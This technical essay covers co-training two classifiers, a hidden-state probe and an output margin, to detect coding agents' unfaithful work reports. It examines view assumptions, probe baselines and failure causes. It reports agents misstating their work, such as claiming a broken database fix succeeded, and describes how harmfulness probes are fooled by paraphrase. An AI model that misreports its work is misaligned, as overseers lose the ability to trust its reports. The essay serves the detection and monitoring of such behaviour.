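# Testing View Sufficiency and Compatibility Before Co-Training on a New AI Task

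## Co-training and the assumptions it makes about two views

Co-training is a machine-learning method for tasks with many examples but few labels. It trains two classifiers on the same task, each from a different partial description of every example, and uses the confident guesses of one as training labels for the other. Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced the method in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* and tried it on web pages.

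Co-training is appealing mostly because it saves money on labelling. A crawler can gather web pages for almost nothing, but a person has to read each page to label it. Co-training is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey of the theory, Mey and Loog (2020) warn that adding unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when the method's assumptions about the data are false. Co-training's assumptions concern the two partial descriptions, or views, and an experimenter can check some of these assumptions before training.

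### The loop

Suppose the task is to find the home pages of university teachers. One view of a page is the text on it. The other is the text of the links that point to it from elsewhere. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a teacher's page, whatever the page itself looks like. So a classifier that reads links can pick out that page and pass it on as a probable positive example, and a classifier that reads pages can learn from it words that none of the hand-labelled pages contained. The loop runs like this:

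1. Train one classifier per view on the few labelled examples.
2. Run both on unlabelled examples. Each selects those it is most confident about and assigns them labels, known as pseudo-labels because nobody has verified them.
3. Give each classifier's pseudo-labelled examples to the other as extra training data.
4. Retrain both, return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Blum and Mitchell pooled all the pseudo-labels and retrained both classifiers on the whole pool. In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, Wang and Zhou (2017) analyse the strict exchange in step 3. They prefer it because a classifier that trains on its own guesses is more likely to overfit.

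The 1998 experiment used 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, and the task was to identify course home pages, which made up 22% of the total. Training began with 12 labelled pages, three positive and nine negative. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled one more page as positive and three more as negative. Averaged over five random splits of the data, the page classifier's error fell from 12.9% with the 12 labels alone to 6.2%. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps, Blum and Mitchell suggest, because links contain too few words to express the distinction well. Multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities reduced the error to 5.0%, from 11.1% before co-training. On this one dataset and target, links provided useful labels for training the page classifier even though they were a poor basis for a final classifier.

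Choosing the most confident examples in co-training helps only if more confident predictions tend to be more accurate. Wang and Zhou point out that when they aren't, a random choice may do as well. The two classifiers also need to disagree on some examples. If they agree everywhere, neither can correct the other, and co-training becomes self-training, where a classifier learns from its own output. The size of the labelled set affects how much the classifiers can improve each other, because they pass on errors if they start with too few labels and have little left to learn from each other if they start with too many.

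Co-training is still in use. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) trains two peer models on pseudo-labels from a large language model and weights each label by its estimated reliability.

### Sufficiency and compatibility

Blum and Mitchell write each example as a pair x = (x₁, x₂), one part per view, drawn from a distribution D. Their first assumption is sufficiency. There is a target function f₁ that gives the true label from x₁ alone, and a target function f₂ that gives it from x₂ alone. For every example that can occur, with true label ℓ,

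f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = ℓ.

Compatibility is the requirement that the two functions never contradict each other:

Pr[f₁(x₁) ≠ f₂(x₂)] = 0.

Compatibility also comes in degrees, measured as one minus the probability that the two functions disagree. Perfect sufficiency implies perfect compatibility, since two functions that always give the true label cannot differ. The reverse does not hold, because two functions that label every page negative are perfectly compatible but worthless. Agreement between views therefore does not prove that either one predicts the true label.

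Unlabelled data is useful because of compatibility. Two candidate classifiers that often disagree cannot be the right pair, and measuring their disagreement requires no labels. In a graph of the data, each distinct page text is a dot on the left, each distinct link text is a dot on the right, and each observed example is a line joining its two dots. If the assumptions hold, all the lines in a connected cluster have the same label, so one trusted label is enough for the whole cluster. More unlabelled examples join clusters together, so fewer labels are needed.

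Real views are rarely sufficient in the strict sense. Mey and Loog describe a looser condition, due to Sridharan and Kakade, under which one view may add at most a small amount of information, ε, about the label once the other is known. The guarantee on average error then worsens by the square root of ε, so even an ε of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound. The condition limits what co-training loses by splitting the description in two, but the best error achievable from both views together may still be high. For example, two views that contain no information about the label satisfy the condition with ε at zero.

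### Conditional independence

The 1998 theory needs one more assumption. The views are conditionally independent if, once the true label is known, one view gives no further information about the other. For any particular values a and b,

Pr[x₁ = a | x₂ = b] = Pr[x₁ = a | f₂(x₂) = f₂(b)],

and the same with the views swapped. Among course pages, in other words, the wording of the page has nothing to do with the wording of the links to it.

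Under conditional independence, one classifier's mistakes act as random label errors when the other classifier trains on its labels. Suppose the page classifier wrongly marks some pages as course pages. Judged by their links, those pages are a random sample of the non-course pages, so no link word goes with the mistake and the link classifier has no pattern to learn from it. Many learning algorithms can average out such random errors, provided the share of positives missed and the share of negatives wrongly marked add up to less than one. Blum and Mitchell use this to prove that a single predictor slightly better than chance, plus enough unlabelled data, can lead to arbitrarily high accuracy, as long as the target is of a kind that algorithms can learn from randomly mislabelled data.

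The argument fails without independence. If the page classifier mistakes seminar pages for course pages, and links to seminar pages usually contain the word "seminar", the link classifier learns that "seminar" marks a course. It then confidently labels more seminar pages as course pages, and the page classifier trains on those wrong labels.

Co-training theory depends heavily on conditional independence, as results that weaken its other assumptions show. Blum and Mitchell show that if the views are conditionally independent, their target functions can disagree quite often. The probability that both are positive times the probability that both are negative must clearly exceed the product of the probabilities of the two ways they can disagree. If both functions are positive on 30% of examples, both are negative on 40%, and each kind of disagreement occurs on 15%, the products are 0.12 and 0.0225.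 These views meet the condition despite disagreeing on 30% of examples. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, drop the requirement that a view determine the label exactly, but they also keep conditional independence.

Blum and Mitchell thought their theorem was so strong that it cast doubt on the independence assumption behind it. Later theorists loosened that assumption. According to Wang and Zhou, Abney found that weak dependence between the views is enough, and Balcan and colleagues replaced independence with "expansion", which roughly means that there must continue to be examples on which one view's classifier is confident and the other's is not. Their result also requires that each view allow an accurate classifier on its own. Others have measured how far views can depart from sufficiency and independence in practice.

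### Two views of an AI model

The examples in a co-training task can also be pieces of an AI model's behaviour. Coding agents, for example, are language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision, then write a report on what they did. One such task is to decide whether that report misstates the work.

Such misstatements are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist, but the routine it called discarded every database command because each block began with a comment. Of 435 reports that the researchers sampled and checked, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

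Unlabelled examples are plentiful. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer visibly objected, and that share grew over time. Because the figure covers only those episodes, it doesn't estimate how many reports are false overall.

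Trusted labels are much scarcer. For the 435 reports, one researcher compared the text with the preceding conversation and the record of commands, and another verified the result. The annotator counted a claim as false only if evidence contradicted it or it went beyond the record, not merely because the agent had never tested it. Of 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected separately, 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work. Co-training was designed for this situation, with a few hundred careful labels alongside some twenty thousand sessions.

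Two views can come from a single prompt, in which a language model is given the record of a session and its final report and is asked whether the report misstates the work, YES or NO. The output view is the model's answer and its scores, especially the logit margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO. A classifier on this view can be as simple as a cut-off on the margin. The hidden-state view is the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it generates anything. Activations are the vectors of numbers the model computes between input and output. A classifier on this view is called a probe and is usually linear.

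The model computes its answer from its hidden states, so these two views lack the separate origins of page text and link text, which different people wrote. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that a single linear projection turns the state at the last prompt position into the scores for the first word of the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write out this step for a model that may only answer YES or NO. If h is the final hidden state and u is the fixed difference between the model's output weight vectors for the two words, the margin is m = u·h. The answer is YES when m is positive and NO when it is negative.

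Conditional independence requires that, among reports with the same true label, knowing h doesn't help predict the answer. But h fixes the answer completely, so the requirement can hold only if the answer never varies among those reports. The model would have to be always right, always wrong, or always give the same answer. A model that is usually right but sometimes wrong on reports with the same label therefore violates the assumption. Taking the activations from a middle layer weakens the dependence, because the answer then also depends on states at other positions in the prompt. But both views still come from one run on the same text, so whatever misled the model probably affected both.

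A plausible candidate is language claiming that the work is complete. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, all nine reports contradicted by the record claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. The numbers are small, but the cue is real. It is also crude, because many true reports claim completion too. If a model relies on it, honest reports of finished work will look suspicious in both its activations and its answer. The two classifiers will then confidently agree on the wrong label, and each round of exchanging labels will reinforce the error.

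Information also flows only from the final hidden state to the margin to the answer. Villuri and colleagues point out that the best possible prediction of the label cannot improve along the way. The output view therefore adds no information about the label beyond what the final state contains. It is useful in co-training because it supplies labels that a probe can learn from and needs almost no training itself. How much more the hidden states contain is less settled. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured factual knowledge in three language models and found that scores from internal computations beat scores from output probabilities by an average relative gap of 40%. On a logic task with exact labels, Villuri and colleagues found a much smaller gap, which nearly vanished in their largest model.

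### Missing information, an untrained classifier, and conflicting targets

When a classifier on one view does badly, or the two classifiers disagree, there are three different possible causes, and co-training can fix only one of them.

A view may lack the information needed to predict the label. In one of the sessions, an agent pushed a fix and then reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it was for an older version of the code. If the prompt had left out the version, no classifier on either view could have caught the error, however many labeled examples it was trained on.

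A classifier can also perform poorly because it has not learned to use information that its view contains. Villuri and colleagues tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet its margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and changing only the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. The output view therefore already contained information about validity. A probe trained on a dozen labels can perform just as badly for a similar reason, and good pseudo-labels can correct this.

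The remaining possibility is that both classifiers work well but predict different things. Whether a report is true and whether the work succeeded are easy to confuse because they often go together. But one agent in the sample of Yang and colleagues created four to-do files as intended, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when it was 10. In the opposite case, an agent fails and admits it. Suppose the model's YES or NO mostly follows whether the work failed, while the probe, trained on trusted labels, follows whether the report is false. The two will agree on most sessions, but they will confidently contradict each other on the to-do files and the honest failure, even though each is right about what it predicts. More rounds of co-training won't help, because each exchange gives both classifiers labels for the other's task.

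## Probe accuracy as evidence that hidden states can predict the label

An experimenter can test whether hidden states are a sufficient view by training a probe on some labelled examples and measuring its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy is strong evidence, since the probe is a classifier that predicts the label from that view. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the hidden states may lack the necessary information, but the probe may also be too simple to extract it, the training set may be too small, or some labels may be wrong.

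### Training and scoring the probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A hidden state often has about 4,000 numbers, so a probe trained on the 435 checked work reports would have far more weights than examples and could fit even shuffled training labels perfectly. Regularisation reduces this risk by penalising large weights. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) puts all the numbers on a common scale and uses one fixed, fairly strong penalty. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tries six strengths and keeps whichever does best on validation data.

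The experimenter also has to choose a hidden state, because the model computes one at every layer for every token (a word or part of a word). No choice works best everywhere. Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous instructions or commands hidden in an email that an AI agent will read (*When Benchmarks Lie*). On one dataset, a probe at the end of the prompt was right 65% of the time and a probe at the last token of the user's message 43%. On another dataset, the probe at the end of the prompt was right 29% of the time and the probe at the last token of the user's message 71%.

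Searching over layers and positions is therefore worthwhile, but the best of fifty scores is partly luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, uses nested cross-validation to avoid this problem. Ordinary cross-validation splits the labelled examples into, say, five folds, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. The nested version runs a second round of cross-validation inside the four training folds to pick the layer. This inner round can also pick the token position and the penalty, and the fifth fold is used only to score the final choice.

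Prompt wording also affects probe accuracy. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message and placed the probe at the end of it. With an instruction to classify the message, average AUC (the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) rose by up to about 4 points on unfamiliar datasets. On two of the three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as "malicious" and "benign". A YES or NO question about whether a work report misstates the work is already a request to classify, so the end of that question is a sensible place to try the probe first.

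How the experimenter forms the folds can change the result more than any of these choices. Fomin used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when every fold contained prompts from every dataset, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One likely reason is that the probes learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those the source determined the label. This can't explain the whole gap, because it was still 12.5 points on datasets that mixed both classes, and projecting out the directions that identified the source did not close it.

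For work reports, the natural group is the code repository. Sessions from one repository share file names, a developer's phrasing and often the same coding agent, so a fair test puts all sessions from a repository in the same fold. Holding out every session of one agent is stricter, and worth doing if the unlabelled data include agents that the labelled data do not. Generalisation across lengths should be checked separately, because agent sessions vary a great deal in length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones.

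The probe's accuracy then needs a baseline for comparison. A classifier that labels every report accurate would be right on 273 of the 435 reports, or 62.8%, so a probe with 65% accuracy has learned very little. A probe trained on shuffled labels should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the procedure is flawed. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of how language models represent ten emotions, the probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, where chance was 10.0%.

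### Text-only baselines

A probe can also succeed by picking up word frequencies that could be counted directly from the text. To check for this, the experimenter trains a second classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a thorough version of this test. It uses the same folds and the same kind of classifier as the probe, but replaces the hidden states with TF-IDF features, which count how often each word occurs in a text and give rare words more weight. It tries single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, and text length alone, then uses the best of these as the baseline.

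For work reports, it would make sense to run this twice, once on the whole prompt and once on the final report alone. A classifier that sees only the report cannot check it against the record, so if the classifier still does well, false reports have a recognisable style that a probe may also be relying on.

Probes' gain over text classifiers varies widely. In *From Encoding to Generation*, word counts identified the emotion 54.6% of the time and the best probe 63.6%. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports much smaller margins for detecting answers that flatter the user. On one model, the text classifier had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.97, and the probe beat it by 0.01 to 0.03. On a second model, the probe's lead was 0.03 to 0.08. In *Why2Speak*, probes were only slightly better than text before the model had reasoned about its decision and far better afterwards,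 as one would expect if the reasoning produced something that the prompt did not state.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) criticizes malicious-prompt probes by comparing them with naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up evidence from counts of words and short phrases (n-grams). When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probes exceeded 98% accuracy, while naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, with most results above 95%. The probes did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. The accuracy of one probe, on a model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 99.4% to 0.5%.

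Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned by rewriting malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became a question about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. After a paraphrase that also changed the structure, it classified 96.0% as harmless. The probe had evidently learned how malicious prompts in its training data were phrased, which was easier than learning whether a prompt was harmful. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested, so the models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

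Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, answer this criticism with a different task. They trained probes on the hidden states of three existing safety classifiers (language models that mark an exchange as safe or unsafe) to predict when a classifier's verdict was wrong. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifier had let through. Text features under nearly the same procedure caught between 7% and 56%, and trailed the probes by at least 21.6 points in every combination. The comparison slightly favoured the probes, because Sandoval and Topcu tuned the regularisation penalty for the probes but fixed it in advance for the text features.

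This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, and Sandoval and Topcu don't present it as a replication. It's often obvious from a prompt's words whether it is malicious, but it's harder to tell from them whether a trained safety classifier has made a mistake, probably because the classifier has already used the obvious words. The main comparison also used random splits of each dataset, so it doesn't address the collapse on unfamiliar sources.

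Detecting false work reports partly resembles both tasks. The label depends on how the report relates to the record. Word counts capture that relation badly, but they easily capture claims of completion, the crude cue that could mislead both views at once. A probe that relies on that cue could still score well in cross-validation.

### What the accuracy proves

A probe's held-out accuracy is a lower bound on how accurately the label can be predicted from a view. If a probe is right on 85% of new examples, the best possible classifier on the same hidden states is right on at least 85%, because the probe is one of the possible classifiers. The bound has sampling error, which can be large with a few hundred labels, and it applies only to data like the held-out data.

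Probe accuracy gives no matching upper bound on how well hidden states can predict the label. If a probe stops improving at 85%, that is the limit of that kind of probe with that training set. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is +1 if the report claims that the tests passed and −1 if it claims that they failed. The second is +1 if the record shows that they passed and −1 if it shows that they failed. The report is false exactly when the product of the two numbers is −1, so a probe that multiplies them classifies every report correctly. But if all four combinations are equally common, any probe that uses a weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance, however many labels it is trained on.

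Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found a case where using only a linear probe would badly underestimate how well hidden states can predict the label. On a task about whether tokens agree with each other, a probe that multiplies two weighted sums scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUC points higher than a linear probe across several sizes of one model family.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that makes the dependence on the probe explicit. Let V be a family of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions on a given layer. Each classifier f in V takes a view x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible label y. Its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true label, so confident mistakes are expensive. The lowest average loss that any member of the family can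 reach is

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the classifiers receive no view and can only use the overall frequency of each label. The usable information in X about Y is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Of the work reports, 37.24% contain a false or unsupported claim, so guessing from that frequency alone gives an average loss of about 0.95 bits per report. If a probe reduced the average loss on new reports to 0.60 bits, the hidden states would contain at least roughly 0.35 bits of information about the label that a linear probe can use.

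If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For any realistic family of functions, it can be far smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages that contain the enemy's full plans. A reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Decrypting the messages greatly increases their usable information without adding any Shannon information.

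The model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain any information about the label that the text lacks. A probe can still beat a text classifier because the hidden states can present that information in a form that a simple classifier can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about learning from embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) instead of n-grams. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) accordingly tests its probes against strong text embeddings on identical splits and treats a win only as an advantage over those particular embeddings. The same reasoning applies to the logit margin, which in principle adds no information to the final hidden state, though a probe trained on a dozen labels may do better with that one number than with the hidden state's 4,000.

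*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a view adds to a baseline the classifier already has. To measure this, the experimenter trains one classifier on text features and another on text features plus hidden states, then compares their losses on new examples. This is more informative than comparing the accuracies of a text classifier and a separate probe, since each can be right 80% of the time on quite different examples.

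### Four causes of a probe ceiling

When a probe stops improving short of the accuracy that co-training needs, each possible cause calls for a different test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A second person labels a sample without seeing the first labels | Frequent disagreement, with the probe's accuracy close to the limit that the label errors set |
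| Too few examples | A learning curve: retrain on growing shares of the data | Accuracy still rising at the full sample size |
| Probe too simple | A richer probe on the same folds | The richer probe is clearly better |
| Information missing from the view | A nearest-neighbour estimate of the lowest achievable error | A high estimate even after allowing for wrong labels |

**Wrong labels** limit the score of even a perfect probe. Let a be the probe's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong. With two classes, probe and label match when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the measured accuracy is

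m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a probe's true accuracy is a = 0.95 and a fraction e = 0.08 of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is m = 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878. A perfect probe would score 0.92. An experimenter who knows e can recover the true accuracy with a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e), which gives 0.95 here.

The correction depends heavily on the probe's mistakes being independent of the labeller's. If confident wording leads both to the same mistakes, the probe's agreement with wrong labels counts as correct, and the formula overstates its accuracy. Without any assumption about how the mistakes overlap, a measured accuracy of 0.92 with 8% wrong labels is compatible with any true accuracy from 0.84 to 1.

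Sandoval and Topcu's study shows such a limit. They trained their probes on verdicts from a language model acting as judge, and those verdicts matched human labels 91.95% of the time on one dataset and 92.98% on the other. A system that copied the judge perfectly could therefore score no higher than that against the human labels. Correcting one safety classifier towards the judge's verdicts lowered its agreement with the human labels from 98.7% to 95.7%. The humans were not necessarily right whenever they and the judge disagreed. The judge applied a written policy that the human labellers may have read differently or never seen, so some of the disagreement may come from labelling by different standards.

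Agreement between two labellers gives a rough estimate of e. If both make mistakes independently and at the same rate, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 92% agreement implies that each is wrong about 4.2% of the time. Mistakes that both make don't show up as disagreements, so the true rate may be higher. The second labeller also has to work without seeing the first's labels, because someone who has seen an answer is more likely to accept it. Yang and colleagues had one researcher verify another's labels of the 435 reports, which is a good way to catch errors but a poor way to estimate their number.

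A learning curve can show whether a probe has **too few examples**. *From Encoding to Generation* reports test accuracy of 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion, 61.6% with 160, 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320. The curve looks nearly flat between 240 and 320 examples, but cross-validation accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.6% over the same step, with a spread of about two points on each figure. Small datasets often produce such ambiguity, so an experimenter should repeat each point on the curve with several random subsets before calling it a plateau.

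**The type of probe** has usually made little difference on large datasets. Oldfield and colleagues trained several types on more than 80,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that were harmful with the share of harmful prompts that were flagged, as a score out of 100. On one layer of a Gemma model, a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.86. A bilinear probe, which also uses products of pairs of hidden-state values, scored 87.82. An MLP, a small neural network with nearly 1.4 million parameters, scored 88.20. On a Qwen model, the bilinear probe and the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe. Sandoval and Topcu likewise found that linear probes beat an MLP and boosted decision trees for all three safety classifiers.

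Lee and Kondor's result is the exception, and it may be more relevant to work reports, where the label depends on comparing two things. A large model may have already made the comparison by its later layers, in which case a linear probe is enough. One way to check is to try a probe that multiplies two weighted sums. For a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, it needs only about 8,000 weights, while a full set of pairwise products would need millions.

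When labels are scarce, a richer probe's failure to improve accuracy proves little. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets, but they expect that their richer probes would need stronger regularisation there to avoid overfitting. With 400 labels, an MLP may do worse than a linear probe simply because it has too many parameters to fit. Researchers who study what a model represents also worry that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the hidden states. This hardly matters for co-training, which needs a classifier that works on new examples, whether or not the model already represents the answer.

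**Missing information** is the hardest cause to establish. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each example the label of the most similar other example. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data and two classes, the error R of this rule and the lowest achievable error R* satisfy

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

If the rule is wrong 18% of the time, R* must lie between 10% and 18%. Wrong labels raise both bounds. If 8% of the labels are wrong at random, the lowest achievable error on the true labels is between 2% and 12%.

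With a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away, and R can be much higher than it would be with unlimited data. Compressing the hidden states to a few dozen dimensions brings neighbours closer, but the estimate then applies only to the compressed version. The search should also skip neighbours from the same repository, for the same reason that the folds do. A low nearest-neighbour error is solid evidence that the information is present, because the rule is itself a working classifier, but a high error is only weak evidence that it is absent. Reading the prompt gives better evidence of absence, because if the prompt leaves out a fact that the label depends on, such as the version of the code that was running, the hidden states can't reliably supply it.

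### Training with few positive examples

About a third of the sampled work reports contained a false or unsupported claim, but other kinds of misbehaviour are much rarer, so co-training for them may have to start with a handful of known cases. Blum and Mitchell started with three positive web pages. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tests whether adding many negative examples, which are usually easy to collect, works better than using a balanced training set.

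One task was to detect spam emails, with 1,750 negatives. The other came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to state something it doesn't believe, with 340 negatives. With between 1 and 10 positives, training on all the negatives raised the average AUC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK, compared with balanced training. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to zero on spam and 0.007 on MASK. For the linear probes, each positive got more weight in training so that the negatives wouldn't dominate.

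The benefit did not fully transfer to text messages. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on them, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 for 1 to 10 positives but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 3 percentage points. A probe trained on thousands of ordinary emails may have learned more about what those emails look like than about spam.

They also asked a language model to write more positives based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Some of the synthetic spam emails were nearly identical. The problem could be more serious for rare misbehaviour, because perhaps nobody knows enough about the real cases to judge whether the synthetic ones resemble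 them.

These gains come from fairly easy conditions. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and each model was probed at only one layer. More importantly for co-training, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes only on emails that the model had classified correctly when asked. The test set therefore contains none of the model's mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether a probe trained on a few positives would correct any of them.

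## Testing whether the model's outputs can predict the label

Like the hidden states, the output view needs to be tested on trusted labels that were not used for fitting. The result depends on which output the experimenter keeps. When a language model is asked whether a work report misstates the work, the view can contain its YES or NO answer, the logit margin between YES and NO, or the share of YES among repeated answers.

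### Answers, margins and repeated samples

The margin m decides whether the model answers YES or NO, and it also fixes how often the model would answer YES if it sampled its answer at random. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, give the formula:

Pr(YES) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of YES, and a margin of 3 to about 95%.

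Each step from the final hidden state to the margin to the answer can lose information about the label but cannot add any. Repeated sampling recovers part of what a single answer loses, because the share of YES answers estimates Pr(YES), but it can take many samples. If one prompt has a 97% chance of YES and another 92%, telling them apart by two standard errors takes about 160 samples of each, whereas comparing their margins takes only one run per prompt.

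This chain applies only to immediate answers. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it computes new hidden states, and its final answer depends on those too. When Villuri and colleagues gave their smallest model 2,048 tokens for reasoning, its accuracy on the logic task rose from 50% to 90.2%. The best cut-off on the immediate margin gave only 81%. Answers that follow reasoning therefore need a separate test.

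Some commercial services hide the scores. An experimenter can then ask the model to state its confidence, but the answers tend to be coarse. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tried this in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, with nine models on three datasets of two-way questions. They converted each stated confidence into a probability of the positive answer, so that 95% confidence in "no" became a 5% probability of "yes". The converted numbers ranked examples well on average, but they took only 1 to 13 distinct levels across 25 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini used only two levels on one dataset. Co-training passes on the few most confident examples in each round, and with two levels there may be no way to select the top 5%.

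Combining ten queries per example gave hundreds of levels in most cases, but the effect on ranking was unpredictable. For Llama-3.1-8B, a learned combination of ten paraphrased prompts raised the area under the precision-recall curve (a ranking score where 1 is perfect) from 0.799 to 0.952 on one dataset but lowered it from 0.943 to 0.790 on another.

Plaud and colleagues use a cheaper method when the service lets users add a constant to a chosen word's score. Subtracting 3 from the score for YES moves the cut-off from 0 to 3, so the model answers YES only if its original margin was at least 3. Users can apply a new threshold with one call per example and don't need to see the margin.

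### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues' logic task shows how much the choice of output can matter. They started with 600 valid conclusions, from 30 logical structures each written out in 20 subject areas. They paired each with an invalid version that differed by a single edit. Most edits reversed a negation. A few swapped two nouns, so that a conclusion that the application built successfully and the module passed its tests became one that the module built successfully and the application passed its tests. The model saw the premises and one conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO.

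Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, was the one that answered YES every time. Yet its margins predicted the label with an AUC of 0.887 without any training. A probe on its hidden states reached 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. The probe read layer 18, in the middle of the network, rather than the final layer, so its lead over the margin was not mathematically guaranteed.

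The answers failed because the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero (an offset of +4.6), and even the invalid conclusions had positive margins. Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold by cross-validation, holding out one logical structure at a time. The new threshold was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only if the model gave YES a probability of at least 95%. This raised accuracy to 81.0%.

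The repair didn't require labels. Half the conclusions were valid, so setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%. For work reports, the equivalent would be to mark the 37% with the highest margins as false, provided the rate of false reports among the 435 checked also holds in the unlabelled sessions. Another label-free method, which estimates the offset by replacing the prompt's content with placeholders, reached only 55.9% because the offset varied greatly between placeholders.

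Results for three sizes of Qwen3 show that the threshold is mainly a problem for the smallest. (Villuri and colleagues computed the differences before rounding.)

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
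| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe AUC minus margin AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free-form accuracy dropped for a different reason. Of its 1,200 responses, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted those as wrong. Restricting the model to the two words solved this completely, and the fitted threshold gave no further improvement. An experimenter should therefore count unusable answers before deciding that a model can't do the task.

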